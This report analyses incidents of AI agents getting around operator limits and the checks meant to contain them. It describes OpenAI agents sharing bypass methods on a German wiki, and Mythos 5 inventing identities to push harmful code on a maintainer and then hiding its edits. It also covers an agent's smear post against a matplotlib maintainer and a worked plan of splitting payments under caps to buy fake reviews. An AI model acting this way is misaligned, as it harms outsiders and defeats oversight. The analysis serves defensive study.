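An operator can restrict what an agent sends or what happens as a result. Let *A* be the set of requests the agent may make, and let *w* describe the computer that receives one. Call the result of request *a* on that computer *f(a, w)*, and let *E* be the set of results the operator would accept. A restriction on the tool requires that

*a* is in *A*,

while a restriction on effects requires that

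*f(a, w)* is in *E*.

An agent that obeys the first rule is guaranteed to obey the second only if every allowed request has an acceptable result on every computer the agent might contact. An engineer can check this for one familiar computer, but not for the whole web, which includes old sites whose owners have forgotten how the sites work.

Even very rare exceptions matter when many agents are searching. Suppose one site in 100,000 responds to an ordinary request by storing a message. A group of agents that contacts 50,000 sites chosen at random has a 39% chance of reaching at least one such site. With 500,000 sites, the chance is over 99%. An agent would still have to discover that the site stores messages, but only one agent needs to do so if it can then tell the others.

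A rule such as "leave no messages on other people's sites" restricts effects. It covers an old wiki that nobody thought to test, but it is harder to enforce because the effect happens on a computer the operator doesn't control. The rule also has to limit which effects it bans. Even an ordinary visit can add a line to a site's records, so a ban on every outside effect would forbid browsing altogether.

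For some tasks, the operator can avoid the problem by giving the agent a stored copy of the web, so that its requests go to the operator's own computer instead of the original sites. The copy may be out of date or incomplete, but this matters little for many questions. For example, a saved table of statistics could answer the agents' questions about cancer rates in Iowa.

Tasks that need live pages require a different compromise. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) recommends limiting which sites an agent can contact, monitoring what it sends and testing whether approved tools can also write. A list of approved sites makes the testing manageable, but a reputable site can still accept edits. Most operators would probably approve Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation found agent activity there too.

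### What Wikimedia found

On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation published the results of its own investigation. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) quotes the statement by Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer. Wikimedia had found edits it believed came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests on practice pages, which Wikipedia calls sandboxes, and none were on pages that general readers see. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval.

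A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool. Wikimedia thinks the agents wanted the tool to fetch data from other websites for them, and it calls the edits "potentially malicious". Agents also tried to use Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts, for the same purpose, but failed. If either attempt had worked, Wikimedia's software would have contacted other sites on the agents' behalf, and a list of sites the agents may contact directly would not have restricted which ones.

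Other agents used Etherpad to keep notes about their tasks. Wikimedia found no evidence that agents had compromised its systems or data, or that they had coordinated through its systems as they had on DseWiki.

Most of the traffic was for reading. The agents requested millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches a public database of facts. Wikimedia says this may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. OpenAI has not independently verified that its agents contributed, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

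If they did, agents could have obeyed a read-only rule and still helped shut people out of the service. A limit on each agent might not have prevented this either, because 300 queries from one agent may look unremarkable even when a thousand agents are sending 300,000 in total.

### What the agents gained from one another

The agents on DseWiki also pooled what they had learned. Each worked on several timed rounds of questions. Some received questions that others had already answered and, according to TechSpot, could then reply almost immediately.

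Suppose an agent has 30 minutes to answer ten questions, and each takes ten minutes to research. Alone, it can answer three. If other agents have already posted eight of the answers and copying one takes a minute, it can copy those eight and research the other two in 28 minutes. Each agent still has the same time limit, but the limit no longer caps the research behind its answers, because the agents that did the earlier research serve as its intermediaries.

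The wiki also preserved information after an agent's session had ended. To see why this matters, suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of discovering a way around some restriction. The chance that at least one of them discovers it is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.632, or about 63%.

A shared channel lets every later agent use a discovery that might otherwise be lost when one agent's session ends. On DseWiki, one agent posted a method for getting around a restriction, and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked. If only one in a thousand agents would make a discovery, a safety test that runs a single agent would miss it 99.9% of the time, but the discovery could soon become common in a group that shares a channel.

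A hired worker may report an odd request, but agents with the same training and the same kind of task probably have less reason to object to one another's requests. A few refusals also make little difference, because one cooperative agent can post an answer for all the others.

It is less clear why an agent would spend time helping others. In a test with several rounds, it might post an answer in one round and find a useful reply in the next. Training on group work might also have encouraged sharing. The posts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and neither requires the agents to have shared a goal beyond doing well on their tasks.

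Messages also don't reliably show what a group does. *Colosseum* (2026), a study of collusion among language-model agents, compared the agents' messages with their actions. A language-model judge found little collusion in the messages between GPT-4.1-Mini agents, but a coalition of them increased its advantage by 18.5% over the baseline. Kimi-K2 agents often discussed colluding and then didn't do it. Some of the plans on DseWiki may also never have been carried out, and agents could have cooperated in ways that their posts don't show.

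Giving every agent different questions would make shared answers useless, but agents could still share ways around restrictions. To limit the group, an operator therefore has to control how agents communicate, including through other people's websites, and count all their requests together.

### The cost to volunteers and the delay in finding out

The agents added roughly 600 posts a day to DseWiki, a site that used to get about two edits a year. Its moderator spent tens of hours deleting their pages, working in the evenings over six weeks. More than half of those six weeks came after the edits had stopped.

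Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, told Reuters on 9 September that OpenAI had not contacted him. Four days earlier, the company had said it was still notifying affected parties. Leitner said people shouldn't blame the AI, because responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it". Wikimedia, which has more staff than a hobby site, also says the extra activity is adding to its server and labour costs.

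The clean-up on DseWiki cost OpenAI nothing, unlike ROME's mining, which cost its own developers money. The shared answers would also have made the test results of OpenAI's agents look better, so a developer watching only costs and scores would have seen little reason for concern.

The moderator had noticed spam by 2 June, and somebody at OpenAI was looking at the site by 21 June. These dates seem to contradict Stanciuc (2026), who writes in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that nobody noticed until late August and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged nothing. The outside researchers were the first to recognise the spam as the work of AI agents and tell the public.

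Neither the moderator nor the developer could easily see the whole incident. A monitor on the agent's side may record only a page request among millions of others, so checks that cover only the agent's direct actions can miss their effects. The site's owner can see the new text but not who runs the program that wrote it. DseWiki's public edit history let outsiders examine the text after the moderator had deleted it and search for the same phrases and user names elsewhere.

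Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. Von Arx's group counted 23 additional sites with credible traces, although Reuters couldn't verify every claim. "We have no idea how much is out there", Von Arx said. Searches like these find only what remains public and recognisable, so they can't establish how many sites the agents used.

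Wikimedia also had to investigate activity on its own systems. In Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, Deckelmann expresses concern about the "difficulty and effort" of investigating the activity and tracing it to its source. She wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify, so that owners can choose how to deal with them. If each request had carried a reliable label, DseWiki's moderator would have known on 2 June whom to contact. The operator would have to attach the label outside the agent's control, and it could still be lost if the agent got another site's software to make the request.

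## Agents that put pressure on a person to act for them

The agents on DseWiki wrote mainly for one another, but in July 2026 an agent wrote to people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. To carry out its plan, the agent needed to get harmful code into a public software project, which required approval from the project's maintainers. It used false identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, and the maintainer refused.

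### The AISI test

AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a test in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran seven models, 122 times in all, to compare an existing network with a new one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. The instructions didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not clearly seen a need for that instruction in models with safety training.

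Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure of nine runs for Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
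| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, submitted a harmful change, and created several false identities to argue for it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also wrote to other people directly, in some cases to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

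On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The testers found the code change in the agent's records and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The monitoring wasn't built to follow this test, so it detected the agent through its network traffic, not through what the agent was writing to people. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident.

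AISI had granted internet access for downloading tools, but the agent used it for something else. No agent escaped or tried to escape the sandbox around AISI's own systems.

### What the rate means

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of all runs and 21% of Mythos 5's, but these figures don't estimate how often the model would behave this way in real use. Some of the actions might have been impossible with the filters on. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed its limits to solve the task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some agents broke them even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

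The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs with unsanctioned actions are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent runs would be.

The zeros for the other five models also don't show that those models won't do this, because they had only about nine runs each on average. A model that did this in one run out of ten would have no incidents in nine runs 39% of the time.

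### Whether the model took its target for a real person

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, a confusing test could be mostly to blame. AISI examined this in a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October.

The researchers took the agent's record from just before it submitted the harmful change and summarized it, as agents routinely do on long tasks. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Starting from each edited summary, they either let the model continue, with simulated replies and no internet access, or asked it what it thought of the plan.

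After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks causes it, but they had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

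As in the wallet case, the model considered another person's interests and reached a convenient answer. Such reasoning can mislead an overseer who reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have accepted Mythos 5's excuse. Anthropic says its systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the AISI test, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

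Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios, each starting from a summary of failed attempts at a security task, and measured how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

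| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
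| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at obstacles might continue once it can get past them. But the newer Anthropic models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The table's figures are not rates of pressuring people, because they also count attempts to deliver code, some of which involved no pressure on a human reviewer.

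### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an agent outside any laboratory put pressure on Scott Shambaugh after he had refused it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account named MJ Rathbun had proposed a small speed improvement for a task that the project had labelled as a good first one. The developer Simon Willison (2026) considered the proposal clearly AI-generated.

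Shambaugh closed an AI agent's code change request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. In his first post on the episode, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he calls closing it "routine". The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and "shame me into accepting its changes".

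The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the framework that Hannah Fry's team used for Cass, inside a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh wrote in a post about the operator, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, that the operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

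According to The Decoder, the operator apologised and claimed not to have commissioned the attack or read it before publication. If that's true, the agent put pressure on Shambaugh without being told to. But the operator is unnamed and has an obvious interest in making this claim, so the case is weaker evidence about what agents do unprompted than the AISI test, where investigators had the full record.

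The sandbox protected the operator's personal data from the agent, but it did not protect Shambaugh, because the harm came from a public post.

The post could also hurt Shambaugh without persuading him of anything. He expected that a person who found it by searching his name would be confused, but he hoped they would ask him about it or look up the exchange. He wondered what another AI agent would do if it found the post. Soon afterwards, Ars Technica published an article about the attack that contained quotations he had never given. The outlet admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Shambaugh guessed that the tool couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI agents, and that nobody had checked the quotations.

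### Pressure compared with hiring

An agent that hires somebody needs money or credit, and the worker knows there is a customer. Pressure needs no budget and leaves no payment for anyone to trace. The person under pressure may think that several users of the project want the change, when one program has written all their messages. (Shambaugh did recognise that he was dealing with an agent.)

The agents in these two cases were trying to get an approval, which, unlike labour, isn't normally for sale. That gives the person more power to stop the plan. If a worker turns down a $20 errand, the agent can hire one of dozens of others, but only a few people can accept a change to a project. The agent can't easily bypass them, though it can try another project.

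A simple model shows where the pressure acts. Suppose a maintainer thinks a change has a probability *p* of being harmful, that a harmful change would cost *L* hours to repair, and that refusing costs *K* hours, counting the value of the lost improvement. Refusing is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > *K*.

Take *p* = 20%, *L* = 100 and *K* = 5. The expected damage is 20 hours, so the maintainer refuses.

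False identities can lower *p*, the maintainer's estimate of the probability that the change is harmful. Suppose three apparent users endorse the change, and the maintainer assumes that each would be twice as likely to endorse a harmless change as a harmful one. The odds of harm fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 32, and *p* falls from 20% to 3%. The expected damage is now 3 hours, less than the time lost by refusing. But if the agent wrote all three endorsements, they would have appeared whether or not the change was harmful, so *p* should have stayed at 20%.

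A public attack raises *K*. If answering it would take the maintainer another 20 hours, refusing takes 25 hours in all, and accepting the code looks like the better choice even though it is no safer. But this calculation omits the further pressure a maintainer can expect after giving in once, which is a good reason to refuse anyway.

### How persuasive AI now is

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The research team includes AISI staff. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human, without being told which.

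In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of an online survey panel to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Some panel members had been selected through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

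| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected panel members | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours and let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It didn't significantly improve their results. (The last row compares them with the AI's results in that second experiment.)

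When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the gap closed and it tied with the coached debaters. Debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a claim was false.

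In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

### Why a donation is a poor guide to breaking a rule

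The donation experiment doesn't test whether 10 minutes of good arguments can overcome a duty to refuse. Giving to a well-known charity is lawful, and most people approve of it. The donors risked at most a pound they had just received, and no employer or colleague would object. By contrast, a maintainer who approves a harmful change risks other people's computers and the project's reputation.

The threefold figure also combines how many people gave with how much they gave. Compared with the canvassers, the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points, and much of its lead came from larger gifts. A maintainer either approves a harmful change or doesn't, so the 6-point difference is closer to what matters here, though still far from it.

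The participants had also volunteered for a paid conversation with a stranger, while a busy maintainer can close the page after one line. A maintainer can check the agent's claims by reading the code, but most people have no such check in a conversation about immigration policy.

However, a real agent could have advantages that the study's AI lacked. The study's AI argued openly for a charity, while a real agent could invent supporters or attack someone's reputation. It could also write to many people and, like the AI in the mail-order story, would need only one to give in before anybody raised the alarm.

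The effects also faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters for elections, but it offers little protection when an agent makes a request that a person can grant in a minute.

A more direct experiment would give volunteers a job in a mock organisation with a clear rule, have an AI or a human try to talk them into breaking it, and count how many did. It would need careful consent and a rule that is harmless to break.

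### Why text alone is enough

In the opening model, an agent added a person's actions to its own by paying that person's price. An agent that persuades or pressures people can get the same actions without paying. Cutting its budget to zero therefore removes only the help it would have had to pay for.

The agents in both cases could open accounts and publish online. A model without internet access couldn't have invented a crowd of users or posted an attack on a blog. But people still act on its answers, as the boxed agent's operator did. If one of those people can release a software update, the model has a channel to every computer that installs it.

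How much a model can do through its readers depends on who they are, as well as on what it can write. A text-only model is more dangerous when it advises someone who can approve payments alone than someone who needs a colleague's signature. Its readers may also be programs. Mythos 5 planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to pick them up, and a program that follows what it reads may carry out a request that a person would question.

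Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong objectives could also use persuasion on the people who audit it. Their work with a slowed-down AI suggests limiting how much a model can write to an auditor, and how quickly, as a precaution. Nobody has tested this on auditors, and shorter answers would leave out things an auditor needs to know.

### What made refusal possible

Open-source projects normally keep a stranger's code out until someone with the right to accept it has reviewed it, so the project stays unchanged if nobody acts. The maintainer in the AISI case caught the harmful change through this kind of review. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly stopped the agent, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable one.

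People need time to stay vigilant, and agents can use up that time. PC Gamer describes a flood of AI-generated proposals at matplotlib. If volunteers have 10 hours a week for review, they can spend half an hour on each of 20 proposals, but only six minutes on each of 100. By sending more proposals, an agent makes it easier for a bad one to get through, even if none of them puts pressure on anyone.

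Shambaugh also had the authority to say no. The project reserved the task for humans, so he didn't have to prove the code was bad or win an argument with the agent about fairness. A rule can't prevent an attack on the person who applies it, but it lets colleagues defend the decision as the project's own. A junior employee who gets a message that appears to come from a director has less of this protection, unless the firm has told staff they may refuse such requests until they have checked them.

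Neither maintainer had to decide quickly. A proposed change can wait a week without much harm to the project, and in that time a maintainer can read the code or ask a colleague who the new supporters are. A claim of urgency is meant to make the maintainer decide before doing either.

The building manager from the first section is in a weaker position. When the office program sends a false warning that the pipes are about to freeze, the manager has the authority to turn up the boiler but isn't used to reviewing such messages, and waiting seems risky. Learning that the sender is a program wouldn't show whether the warning is true, since programs also send genuine ones. The manager would do better to check a thermometer that the program doesn't control.

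## Checks on identity, payment and supply

A thermometer is a good check on a false warning about frozen pipes because the office program can't change the thermometer's reading. Several rules and proposals similarly rely on checks outside the agent's control, at points where it has to deal with others, such as the operator who holds its money, a website, a bank or a supplier. The people applying these checks don't need to know what the agent is planning, but they usually see only a small part of what it is doing.

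### Limits set by the operator

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI described the basic controls in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in 2023, when agents were still unreliable and few people used them. They suggest that whoever runs an agent should forbid some actions outright and require a person's approval for others, such as a large, irreversible payment. The agent could also stop at regular intervals until somebody authorises it to continue. For everything else, the user would get a ledger of the agent's actions, and a second AI system could monitor those actions.

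The white paper warns that a capable agent might get around a fixed restriction by emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action, while hiding the result from the user. It proposes letting the agent reach the outside world only through monitored channels. That would help with a suspicious email, but the agents on DseWiki posted messages in a way that a monitor could have recorded as page requests.

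At Anthropic's office shop, a person approved every purchase the agent made, while at Andon Market staff approve only the significant ones. Operators are in the best position to limit an agent's purchases, because they know its instructions and can record every payment it makes through their systems. But they mostly choose the limits themselves, and a limit on the size of a payment doesn't restrict what the payment is for.

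### Fifteen small payments a day

The owner of the shop from the first section, where an agent has to raise the customer rating, now lets the agent spend $50 a day and wants to approve any payment above $20. This rule would catch some mistakes. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai) mentions a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. The rule would have required the owner's approval for that purchase.

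Suppose the agent decides to obtain fake reviews and divides the work among strangers.

| Job | Price | Number per day | Daily cost | Label in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the product in a kitchen | $3 | 5 | $15 | Product photo |
| Write a few lines as a happy customer | $2 | 5 | $10 | Copywriting |
| Post the photo and text from a personal account | $5 | 5 | $25 | Promotion |

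No payment comes near $20 and the daily total is exactly $50, so every payment passes. After 30 days the agent has made 450 payments, spent $1,500 and obtained 150 fake reviews. The photographers did an ordinary job, and the writers may have thought they were drafting an advertisement. The people who posted the reviews knew more, but each knew about only one post.

An owner who read the whole ledger would see a shop paying for marketing. An honest campaign could produce the same entries if the photos and text appeared on the shop's own page and people shared them in posts marked as paid.

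Lowering the approval threshold to $4 would send the owner 150 requests a month, all labelled "promotion, $5". A weekly cap of $200 would cut fake reviews from 35 a week to 20, but would restrict an honest campaign just as much. The daily limit has no end date, so the agent can spend $18,250 in a year.

The ledger has only names, dates, amounts and labels the agent wrote. To judge these payments, a reviewer would also need to know what the agent asked each worker to do, where the photos and text ended up, whether the people posting had bought the product, and whether their posts disclosed the payment. The agent's goal matters too, since a campaign aimed at a rating deserves a closer look than one aimed at sales. If the agent uses several hiring sites, the reviewer needs the records from all of them.

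Checking what a few payments bought would be more useful than approving all of them. If every post is fake, reading one is enough to find a fake. If 15 of the 150 are fake, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one. Checking the sample at five minutes per post takes an hour and 40 minutes, while approving all 450 payments at two minutes each takes 15 hours.

Sampling works here because the posts are public and a fake review is improper by itself. It would not show whether a job like the RentAHuman telephone calls to a library was improper, because a reviewer would also have to see what the agent did next.

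### Finding out whose agent it is

A hiring site could connect the shop's jobs more easily if each carried a reliable identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes such identifiers. Each ID refers to one running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. It can also carry details such as which company runs the instance and what incidents it has been involved in. If the instance starts others to help it, their IDs can point back to the original.

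A website needs a way to verify an agent's ID, because anyone can copy a name. Somebody might alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. A digital signature can expose a forgery, but the website also needs evidence that the ID belongs to the agent it is dealing with.

An ID can link an agent to its user without revealing the user's name to everyone. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare linking an agent to a legal person with linking a car to its driver through a licence plate and a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it to anyone with a good reason to ask, such as a legal claim.

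Safety certificates for agents would need to be treated with more caution. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Another approach traces an agent only after something has gone wrong. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes putting distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that runs the model can then search its records for the session containing it. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. Other canaries encode the signal in the meaning of the text so that it survives paraphrasing.

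DseWiki's moderator could have used something like this without a registration scheme, if the companies he asked were willing to search their records. It wouldn't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on a private computer, because no company would have records of it.

The agent shouldn't be in charge of the identity check. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a test by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which language-model agents were supposed to authenticate each other but occasionally agreed to skip the check. Ordinary software would prevent this by refusing any connection without valid credentials.

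Standards for these checks are still developing. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on agent identity and authorisation, an area that some in finance call "know-your-agent". Companies that sell agent platforms and security products increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in a different format. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a recommendation that an authoritative registry should record an owner for every identity.

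### A duty to say that one is a machine

Some laws require disclosure that a system is AI, even where there is no ID check. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty was scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

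Under a duty like the EU's, a provider would have to prevent the lie that GPT-4 told the TaskRabbit worker in 2023. It is less clear how the duty applies when a general-purpose agent writes to a stranger during a task, because the Act refers to systems *intended* to interact directly with people. A provider could argue that it intended its agent to interact only with the customer.

Disclosure also leaves out much of what a worker or maintainer would want to know. Chan and colleagues point out that a person may know they are dealing with AI but not which system it is or whom to pursue if it causes harm. In the shop, the photographer could read an honest notice that "an AI agent posted this job" and still not know where the picture was going.

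### A signed permission to pay

Payment systems are usually designed on the assumption that a person initiates each payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, instead uses a signed record of what a person has allowed an agent to do. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

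AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how a purchase works when the user is away. The user signs an open *mandate*, which sets conditions for the purchase. The agent finds something that seems to meet them and signs a closed mandate for that order. The merchant then checks the goods against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment.

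The specification treats a shopping agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires both the checks and the screen where the user approves the mandate to run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, not in a language model.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists conditions that cover most of the shop owner's rule. The owner can set a maximum of $20 per payment, a budget of $50 and a list of allowed payees. But the budget applies to the whole mandate and doesn't renew each day. Each morning, the owner could sign a new mandate that expires that night. The protocol also permits new types of condition, so somebody could define a daily limit. If a payment falls outside the conditions, the merchant or the credential company can ask the owner to return and approve it.

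An agent can exceed its total spending limit by making several payments at once. Suppose it has spent $40 of its $50 and sends two $8 payments at the same moment. If the system checks both against the remaining $10 before recording either, both pass and the total reaches $56. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money before issuing permission for each payment, so only $2 would be left when the system checked the second request. The same step would check both the per-payment limit and the total limit.

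None of this would expose the fake reviews. The credential company receives the payee, the amount and a code calculated from the order, but it doesn't need the order itself, so it could count the 450 payments without learning what the workers had to do. A merchant, or a hiring site acting as one, has the details of its own orders but not of orders placed elsewhere. The records would help in a dispute by proving that the owner had authorised payments of this size, but they wouldn't show what the payments were for.

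A mandate also restricts only payments made through the protocol. The OpenAI model that paid a fee from somebody else's account used a network that required no such permission. The current specification also does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for working to replace passwords. The alliance is using AP2 and a related system from Mastercard as a starting point for common standards, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. But *Provable Authority* also lists separate protocols from Visa and from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, so merchants don't yet have a single system to adopt.

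### Checks by cloud companies and DNA suppliers

An agent needs computers to run more copies of itself, and a cloud company can ask who is renting them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and to report some who train very large AI models. The department hadn't finalized the rule by the end of 2025.

An identity check would stop an agent that had no person to sign for it, but not Karnofsky's imagined "AI headquarters", where human allies rent the servers in their own names. To learn more than who rented the servers, the cloud company would have to look at how customers use them, as Alibaba Cloud's firewall did when it flagged ROME's mining traffic.

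Cloud companies can also switch machines off. Shavit and colleagues suggest that these companies could act as a backup when a user cannot or will not stop a harmful agent. Some shutdowns might be automatic, for example after a sudden surge of jobs from unknown accounts. The company would need to know roughly which agents it is running and have rules to keep it from shutting down harmless work.

Firms that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions or refuse the order. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has had a common screening protocol since 2009, but membership is voluntary.

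Governments have started to support order screening with rules. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revised policy within 90 days, but none had appeared by the end of the year. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules for the EU. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024.

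### Who answers for the agent

Checks before a transaction will miss some mistakes, and then somebody has to bear the loss. Riedl and Desai compare AI agents with human agents under US law, where a person (the *principal*) authorises another to act for them. An agent's actual authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. If a principal allows up to $100 for overnight delivery and a human agent exceeds that authority by spending $150, the agent would owe the extra $50.

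Software can't pay the $50 or face a penalty, so the loss falls on a person or a company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

A spending limit that the seller doesn't know about may not protect the owner either. If the shop's agent places a $300 order with a seller who reasonably believes that the owner authorised it, the owner may have to honour the contract despite the $50 limit. A signed mandate would help both sides, because the seller could check its conditions before accepting the order.

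Riedl and Desai also discuss loyalty. An agent told to find an item for under $500 might choose one at $450 over one at $425 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller of the $450 item. The purchase is within the limit, so a spending cap wouldn't reveal the problem. A human agent who did this would breach a duty to the principal.

Responsibility for harm is harder to divide. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent for supplies to make a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have trained it better, the company running it could have required approval, the user could have withheld the authority to buy, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or company should answer for any direct harm that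 would otherwise go uncompensated, and that agreed standards of good practice would help to decide which one.

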